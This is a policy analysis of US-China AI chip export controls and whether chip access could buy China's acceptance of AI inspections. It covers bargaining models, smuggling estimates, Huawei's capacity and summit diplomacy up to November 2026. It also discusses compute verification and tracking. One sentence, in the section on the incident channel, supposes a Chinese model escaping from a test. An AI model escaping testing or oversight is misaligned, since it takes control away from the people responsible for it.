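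In the model, L is higher when a country expects conflict. With A at 10 and p at 0.8, an ally with an L of 2 would gain 5 by joining, and China would gain 2 if its L were 5. If China thinks war over Taiwan is likely, its L might be 8, and it would lose 1 by joining. Taiwan and South Korea fit this pattern, since both relied on the United States for protection when they gave up pursuing nuclear weapons.

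Drezner's argument is weaker when both sides make the same concession. If the United States also freezes its largest training runs, China gives up less relative to its rival. But equal limits would still leave China behind, and denial is meant to widen that gap.

### What inspectors need to see

Even governments that want limits may fail to agree on how to check them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) start from a puzzle like Fearon's: two countries in an arms race could both save money by agreeing to build less, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle, because it has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They find evidence of this problem in the inspections of Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the two world wars and in the Cold War. Their main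 model lets only one side arm, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

An inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre might also learn how well Huawei's products perform, which military units use them and where a missile or cyberattack would do the most damage. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a notice for a seminar by Vaynman, makes the general point that information used to monitor an agreement can also expose other capabilities and targets.

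Suppose China has ten large data centres. The United States will trust an agreement only if inspectors can visit at least six, and China will accept visits to at most four. The two countries can't agree on a number, even if both want the limits the agreement would set. If a less revealing inspection method led China to accept visits to seven, they could agree on six or seven. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers, similarly argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

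Offering more chips is an awkward way to overcome this obstacle. It would raise A, which could compensate China for a higher I. But the more chips the United States sold, the more it would want to know about their use, which would raise I again. A wide American lead might also raise I, since a stronger rival can do more with what it learns.

Hostility alone does not rule out an agreement. A review of past arms control in War on the Rocks found that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

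### Pressure first, agreement later

Chris McGuire makes the most direct case for denial as a route to inspection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia.

McGuire argues that China currently cares more about catching up than about AI safety. The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in 2024, and McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He expects China to refuse any serious limits, or to accept them and cheat, as long as it is only about eight months behind and believes it can close the gap.

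McGuire sees three options. The United States could loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster that frightens China into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", closing every loophole in the controls until its lead grows to 18 or 24 months. McGuire recommends the last, arguing that Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a grave threat and want even modest limits on it. McGuire also expects them to keep to any agreement, because superior American AI could detect cheating and help to punish it. Until then, McGuire thinks any dialogue should cover safety but not export controls.

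Since McGuire would not sell China chips in exchange for an agreement, pA drops out of the model, and China joins only if R is greater than I + L. A wide American lead could raise R by making limits on American AI more valuable to China, and lower L by making China give up hope of catching up. If R rose from 3 to 8 and L fell from 5 to 2, joining would be worth 8 − 4 − 2 = 2. But R also depends on what the United States is willing to give up. McGuire expects China to have little leverage in the talks, and with such a wide lead the United States might offer very little. If it offered limits worth only 5 to China, joining would be worth −1.

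*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more extreme scenario, in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work and the United States owns about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that it will lose control of its future and threatens war. To avoid war, Washington lets China check that American AI development is proceeding slowly. China might also receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains. The huge American lead does produce an agreement, but the United States has to accept most of the inspection, because China has little compute to monitor.

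McGuire's own historical example also weakens the argument. McGuire writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States had been well ahead in nuclear weapons for years before the crisis, so a large lead had not been enough to produce an agreement. The first treaties to limit long-range missiles and missile defences came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

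McGuire could reply that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to leads in AI. A country with a few hundred nuclear missiles can deter one with thousands, but a country with weaker AI may have no such protection. An American lead in AI might therefore frighten China more than the American lead in nuclear weapons frightened the Soviet Union. This is possible, but it also makes China's reaction harder to predict.

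### A lead as time for caution

Anthropic and Amodei support denial for a broader set of reasons. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it benefits from restrictions on them, but this does not make its arguments wrong. *2028* proposes tighter controls that might secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would release models with fewer safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also argues that efforts to engage China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

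Part of this case does not depend on China agreeing to anything, because controls could extend the American lead and give developers time to work on safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gave the example of a two-year lead. American developers could spend six months of it making their systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. With an eight-month lead, the same delay would leave them only two months ahead.

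In September, Amodei turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI companies would first admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Democratic countries would then coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Finally, they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with serious attention to verification. In November, Amodei described the last step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the two governments' hotline for reporting AI incidents.

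This plan, like McGuire's, offers China no chips for its cooperation, so its appeal to China would have to come from R. It has an advantage here because American companies would already be slowing down. But Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*, a critical essay on the plan, that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. China would therefore gain a slower rival but not an equal position.

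Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closer to conditional access. Democracies would form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking tools among themselves, and deny them to adversaries. Other countries, ideally all of them, could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Like the Montreal Protocol, this would give outsiders a way in. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression. China's leaders could therefore have to give up tools they use to stay in power, which they may find much harder to accept than any limit on training runs.

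Much of the disagreement over this strategy concerns timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period for AI would fall between 2026 and 2030. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that since at least 2017, people in the field have been predicting that human-level AI is two years away. It also questions the assumption in Anthropic's paper that countries could put new AI abilities to use almost at once.

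If ChinAI is right, the leverage may run out too early, because Chinese chipmakers would have more time to reduce A. In September, Amodei replied that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That strengthens the case for an early critical period, but it also leaves less time to negotiate an agreement and train inspectors.

### Are chips still worth bargaining over?

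A Chatham House article from April 2026 casts doubt on whether chips give the United States lasting leverage. Smugglers move them through other countries, developers find ways to do more with the same hardware, and countries increasingly gain from using AI widely as well as from owning the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower cost than its American rivals despite having fewer chips.

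All this improves China's outside option and so lowers A. If smuggling alone met 30% of China's needs, A would fall from 10 to 7 and the offer at p = 0.8 would narrowly fail. Stricter enforcement could restore A, which is a point in McGuire's favour, but in the model it leads China to join only if Washington is then willing to sell chips.

Anthropic disputes the claim about efficiency. It argues that researchers find better training methods by running experiments that require compute, so a country with more chips should also discover more of the improvements. On this view, DeepSeek's success does not show that clever engineering can replace hardware. Chatham House concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but its argument depends only on the weaker claim that chips will be worth less to China by the time anyone negotiates than they are now.

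Chatham House recommends layered controls: thresholds on training compute, restrictions on how people can use powerful models, and checks on who accesses them through the cloud. It proposes these to limit an adversary's AI, not to bargain with, but the United States and its partners could later relax any of them in return for inspection.

Belfield makes a more modest case for keeping the controls, arguing that they preserve the option of using the chip supply for other purposes later. That option can lose value over time. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, although it is hard to say how much of that drive would have happened without them.

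### Distrust and the fear of a closing window

Critics of maximum pressure think it may worsen the other terms in the model. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that controls on chips and tools have slowed China down, but say the controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI. If Chinese leaders see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety, build enormous data centres or even go to war. Brundage and Werner want Washington to keep competing while reassuring Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese government. Both countries would then need to make their promises verifiable, probably by tracking compute.

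Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead, which Americans may see as a margin of safety, could make China think it is running out of time to act. The essay cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were about to build human-level AI. China might act early because the United States could not credibly promise to use its future power with restraint, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any country builds superintelligence.

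A numerical example shows how new controls could make China either more or less willing to accept inspection. Suppose that before the controls A is 7, p is 0.8, and the other terms are unchanged. Joining is then worth −0.4, so China narrowly refuses. The controls raise A to 10. If they also damage trust a little, so that p falls to 0.7, joining is worth 1 and China accepts. But if p falls to 0.6 and I and L each rise by 1, joining is worth −2, and China is less willing to accept inspection than before the controls. Neither side of the debate has measured these effects, and the best available evidence is China's reaction to the controls so far.

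Supporters of the controls can reply that most of the diplomatic damage is already done. The United States has restricted chips since 2022, and lifting the controls now would give up the advantage they created without making China forget them. The satellite sanctions of the 1990s also suggest that relief without firm conditions produces mainly promises. Critics can answer that Washington has plenty of other leverage over China but very little of its trust, so gaining more leverage may not be worth losing more trust. Ending a hostile policy might restore some of that trust, if not all.

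The United States could also reassure a rival without sending it chips. Brundage and Werner suggest that the American government fix security flaws in widely used open-source software, which would benefit China too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Reassurance about AI would have to cover companies as well as the government. The same paper reports that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to the United States more broadly.

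The language used to justify export controls may matter separately from the controls themselves. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about the controls but thinks that aggressively adversarial rhetoric makes good outcomes less likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames the idea of a zero-sum race for weak international commitments, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which bound its signatories only to meet again. The race may even be partly imaginary, since according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If so, L may be smaller than McGuire assumes, and hostile rhetoric could raise it.

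Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Such a deal would reduce L, and the threat would make refusal worse for China. But the threat would help only if China believed that Washington would withdraw it after an agreement.

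## How much is American compute worth to China?

An offer of American chips is worth the compute it would add to what China can make or obtain without a deal. That is currently a lot, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough fast memory, but China already gets some American chips through smuggling.

### The gap today

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1. In a separate count of chip ownership, Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and falling. That count excludes smuggled chips, which may add another 3%.

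Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed, usually on 8-bit numbers, by that of Nvidia's H100, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two analysts' estimates of China's total. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million, but this involved a good deal of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

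The gap is even wider between individual data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, to estimate how much heat its cooling units could remove, and from that how much power its computers could use. They then inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales figures. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

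### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It compares better on memory bandwidth, which helps when running trained models. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it has as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's current B300 at $40,000.

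High-bandwidth memory is also what Huawei lacks most. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while half use a slower kind that is easier to get. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

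Chinese factories also cannot buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does, and Epoch expects this gap to last until 2030. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its new chips, but Somala and Bye (2026) still concluded in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

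Even so, Ascend chips now do work they could not do before. DeepSeek once tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Its V4 models, released in April 2026, run on Ascend chips, and Huawei said its chips had done part of the training for the smaller one, V4-Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. In December DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash.

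Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reported that a team led by Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. But when V4 came out, the South China Morning Post wrote that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. The large training runs that a safety agreement would limit are therefore also the work for which China most needs foreign chips.

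### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. Epoch combined two methods. The first added up known cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators have found, which Epoch puts at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

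The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for just over a million H100s. Newer chips would do more computing with the same power. The figure is within Epoch's range, but it covers most of a year of smuggling that Epoch's estimate does not.

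The public evidence that banned chips reach China through other countries comes from trade records. Suppose a server made in Taiwan goes to Malaysia and then to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan, because it lists the country where goods were made. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China. This gap suggests that many servers arrive through other countries. But as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the servers contain banned chips, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers.

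The analysis uses prices to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. But the average is a poor guide to how many were AI servers. Suppose ordinary servers cost $20,000 and the average is $400,000. If AI servers cost $500,000 each, they make up 79% of the units. If they are whole racks at $4 million each, they make up less than 10%. AI machines account for nearly all the spending in both cases, so average prices are better evidence of the trade's value than of the number of machines.

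A high price is also not proof that a sale was illegal. The average price rose sharply in 2026, the year Washington began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case, so some of the expensive servers may have been sold under licence.

Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If it were all servers with eight B300 chips, at $400,000 per server, it would amount to about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 480,000, so about half a million a year is a reasonable working figure.

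### Distillation

China also gets some of the benefit of American compute without the chips, through distillation. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This lets the developer skip many of the expensive experiments that went into the stronger model.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese AI that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That conclusion is qualitative, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many chips this extraction, known as distillation, saves. Distillation can reduce the compute needed to build a model of a given ability, but serving that model to millions of people takes as many chips as it would without distillation.

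In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against smuggling, rented chips and distillation at the same time (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Chinese models may now fall as much as nine months behind (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). If the new measures work, an offer of chips will become more valuable to China.

### What an offer could add

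The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200 chips would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so the shipment would also exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has.

Chinese companies might not be able to afford much more than that. According to Brookings, they lack capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so a year of Alibaba's budget would buy at most 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and fewer after paying for buildings and electricity. China would remain well behind the United States even if it could buy American chips freely. But 1.1 million is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, so access to American chips would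 be valuable even to a single company.

### Did the controls cause domestic substitution?

Denial makes an offer more valuable today, but it may make a later one less valuable by speeding up domestic substitution.

Some of the substitution began before the controls of October 2022. China's national chip plan dates from 2014, and Huawei released CANN, the software that developers use to program Ascend chips, in 2018. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production was under way for years before the AI boom. "East Data, West Computing", a state plan to build more data centres, was only a year old in 2023, according to Hanso (2025). The plan is weaker evidence because China can meet a target for total compute with foreign chips.

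There is also evidence that the controls accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on the Hangzhou municipal government's website, says they did, but Chinese officials have an interest in making the controls look counterproductive. Huawei's engineering choices are stronger evidence. It appears to have designed one version of the Ascend 950 around slower memory because it could not get enough of the fast kind. It also plans to stack layers of circuits because it lacks the best lithography machines, and to first do so in an Ascend chip in 2030. Besi, a leading maker of machines for such stacking, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

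Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Without the controls, fewer developers would have spent time adapting their models to Huawei's Ascend chips and finding faults that the company could fix.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, replies that China would probably create demand for Huawei's chips anyway, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Beijing has told companies not to buy some American chips. The institute also argues that Huawei's real problem is making enough chips, because the controls on chipmaking tools hold back its suppliers. One piece of evidence for this is that Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded its supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves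 global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, customers who cannot buy from Nvidia do little to raise its output this year. But they improve Huawei's software and give its suppliers a reason to build new factories, which will matter more later. The controls on finished chips therefore probably encourage China to replace American chips with its own, while the controls on memory and chipmaking tools slow this down. So far, the memory shortage seems to have had the larger effect.

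### How the inducement may change by 2030

Suppose a deal ended smuggling and let China buy a tenth of Nvidia's output each year, about the same as China's share of AI compute since 2022. At the B300's price, the chips would cost about $37 billion in 2026, roughly twice Alibaba's yearly AI budget. The table compares the new compute China would get each year with and without the deal, in millions of H100-equivalents.

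| Case | Huawei's output | Smuggled without a deal | Bought under a deal | Total with a deal ÷ total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2030: Huawei does well, Nvidia stops growing in 2028 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2030: both grow quickly | 12 | 8 | 40 | 2.6 |
| 2030: Huawei grows slowly, smuggling stops | 4 | 0 | 40 | 11 |

The figures of 12 and 18 million come from Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. The 4 million figure assumes that Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and then doubles its output each year. Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million in 2028. The first 2030 case keeps Nvidia's output at that level, and the other two assume that it doubles each year to 400 million. Doubling each year would be a little slower than recent growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the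 amount of compute sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Smuggling without a deal stays at about 2% of Nvidia's output in every case except the last.

On these assumptions, a deal would more than double China's new compute today, and by 2030 could multiply it by 1.4 to 11. The lowest figure is the least likely, because it requires Huawei to succeed while Nvidia makes no progress for two years. American compute will therefore probably remain an inducement until 2030, although all these figures would be lower if they included rented compute and chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors. They also assume that the controls on memory and chipmaking tools hold. If China could buy both freely, Huawei might make more than 18 million H100-equivalents, and the multiple could fall below 1.4.

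## How has China reacted to the chip controls since 2022?

China has responded to American chip controls mainly with trade measures. It has also discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips they could still get. The controls have not led China to break off talks on AI. The two governments discussed AI in 2024 and again in 2026, while the United States tightened its controls on memory, chipmaking tools and rented compute. The talks produced general principles and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limits on AI and no inspections.

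The table lists the main American decisions alongside what China did at about the same time. Several of China's moves had causes other than chips.

| Date | American controls | Chinese moves and joint talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips begin | In December, China files a complaint at the World Trade Organization |
| October 2023 | Washington tightens the limits on chips | In November, Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
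| May 2024 | – | The two governments hold AI talks in Geneva |
| July 2024 | – | China suspends nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan |
| November 2024 | – | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | New controls cover memory and more tools | China bans exports of three minerals to the United States |
| April 2025 | Washington stops free sales of the H20 | China restricts rare earths in response to tariffs |
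| July 2025 | Washington says it will allow H20 sales again | China summons Nvidia over alleged backdoors |
| December 2025 | Trump announces sales of the H200 | Chinese companies go on to order few |
| May 2026 | – | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | – | China seeks looser controls, and the two countries agree on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers rented compute | China threatens countermeasures, then hosts Trump in Shenzhen |

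### AI talks under Biden

Fudan University traces the official dialogue on AI to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, a month after Washington had tightened its limits on chips. The talks took place in Geneva the following May. McGuire blames the lack of progress on the Chinese delegation, which complained there about the chip controls.

In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government had an institution with both the expertise and the authority to deal with the most capable models. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation.

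In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It has had several chances to suspend AI talks over the chip controls in the same way, but has not done so.

That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted AI to make that decision, and it included no way to verify compliance.

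About two weeks after Lima, the United States introduced the new controls on memory and chipmaking tools. China retaliated the next day by restricting mineral exports, but it did not withdraw from the Lima statement. The Geneva channel ended soon afterwards. Asia Society attributes this to the change of administration in Washington and the use of generalists to staff the talks, rather than to the chip controls.

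### Three summits in 2026

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point, but Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the two governments also described the summit as a whole differently, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

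The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent was leading. In September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent proposed the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

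Trump was publicly much less enthusiastic. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI to remain under human control.

The summit's official results on AI fit into three sentences. In both the American and Chinese versions, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, plan another round for November and agree to create a channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the Chinese had agreed to the term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence.

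Neither version defines an incident. As Berkowitz pointed out, it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to report. For example, if a Chinese model had escaped from a test but had not yet harmed anyone, a Chinese official could not tell from these texts whether to call Washington.

The two countries also agreed to work on a memorandum about crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the recent stability last. This is a reasonable case for modest agreements, because regular meetings between officials may continue through a quarrel between presidents, although the Geneva channel did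 not survive a change of president.

### Did Trump and Xi agree on "minimum guardrails"?

After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, several reports said that the two presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase from an interview Trump gave to NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

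Xinhua's official account of the meeting between Xi and Trump, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. A longer official account in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither account mentions guardrails or the round of AI talks planned for November.

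Trump and Xi also met Russian president Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Its four points, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), do not include AI.

Similarly, Bessent announced the statement on military decisions on American television the day after the summit, and neither Chinese account contains it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These rules differ, because a drone that chose its own target in a small border clash would break the first but perhaps not the second.

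Xi's words about human control are compatible with either rule, so Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But they are also compatible with almost any policy short of giving AI full control of the military. The Lima statement was narrower and firmer, because it covered one specific decision and both governments published it. Anyone who cites Shenzhen as evidence that China accepts limits on AI is relying on American officials' accounts of a private conversation.

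### Retaliation with minerals

China's strongest response to the controls has been to restrict exports of minerals that other countries buy mainly from China. On 3 December 2024, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, almost certainly in response to the controls on memory that Washington had announced the day before. Gallium and germanium are used in certain chips and optical equipment.

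It is harder to tell whether China's rare earth controls were a reaction to the chip controls. Rare earths go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives, and China refines most of the world's supply. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, after Trump had announced steep tariffs. ABC News describes the licensing as a response to the tariffs. The dates support this, because the US government did not tell Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 until several days later.

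In October 2025 China imposed a far broader set of rare-earth controls. It was responding to a US rule, issued less than two weeks earlier, that extended export blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, the United States agreed to suspend its rule for a year and China agreed to suspend its new controls. China thus won relief from an American export control without promising anything about how it would use the technology.

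However, the relief covered only the newest measure. The bans on the best chips and chipmaking tools stayed in force, and the dispute over minerals continued. In September 2026 the White House was still working to restore rare-earth shipments to what it called "appropriate levels".

This kind of retaliation matters for a safety agreement because it gives China another way to get chips. In the bargaining model above, r was the chance that China would have access to chips even if it refused to join. With r at 0.1, China joined, for a net gain of 1. If Chinese leaders think they can use rare earths to raise r to 0.3, the gain from access falls from 7 to 5, the net gain from joining falls to −1, and China refuses. The United States therefore weakens its bargaining position on safety each time it trades access to chips for something else.

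### Turning down American chips

In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government would again let it sell its H20 chip in China. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. Nvidia said its chips had none.

The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. The lawmakers wanted location checks to catch smugglers. Their proposal had not become law, so it was not evidence about the H20, but it gave China a reason to worry about later chips.

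This dispute matters for conditional access. If a chip in a Guizhou data centre regularly sent its location to the American company that made it, Washington would see a modest safeguard that made the chip safer to sell, but Beijing would see a device reporting to a company under American law, which might gain the ability to switch it off through a future update. Announcing the feature would answer the charge that it was hidden, but Beijing would still worry about who controls it.

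In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. Something similar seems to have happened with the much stronger H200. In November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own. Bessent had an interest in presenting the sales as harmless, but according to AsiaOne, he also said Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, which makes the lack of orders more surprising.

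Chinese buyers still pay for large numbers of smuggled chips, so weak demand is not a good explanation. Roytburg also reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests in Washington in September, which suggests that the government still wants foreign chips.

China may be refusing the chips because it fears they are insecure, because it wants to guarantee customers for Huawei, or because it is holding out for better chips and for the tools and memory that would let it make its own. The H200's score for total processing performance is more than six times the H20's, and Trump approved it within five months of the summons, so Beijing may have concluded that holding out worked. No public evidence shows that he approved it because China held out.

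All three motives make it harder to trade chips for inspections. Chinese companies might gain a great deal from American chips, but the government decides whether to accept them, and it has been willing to go without second-best chips. An offer would probably have to include better chips than the H200 or a firm promise that supplies would last.

### The reply to the November rule

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented compute. Two Chinese ministries responded the next day.

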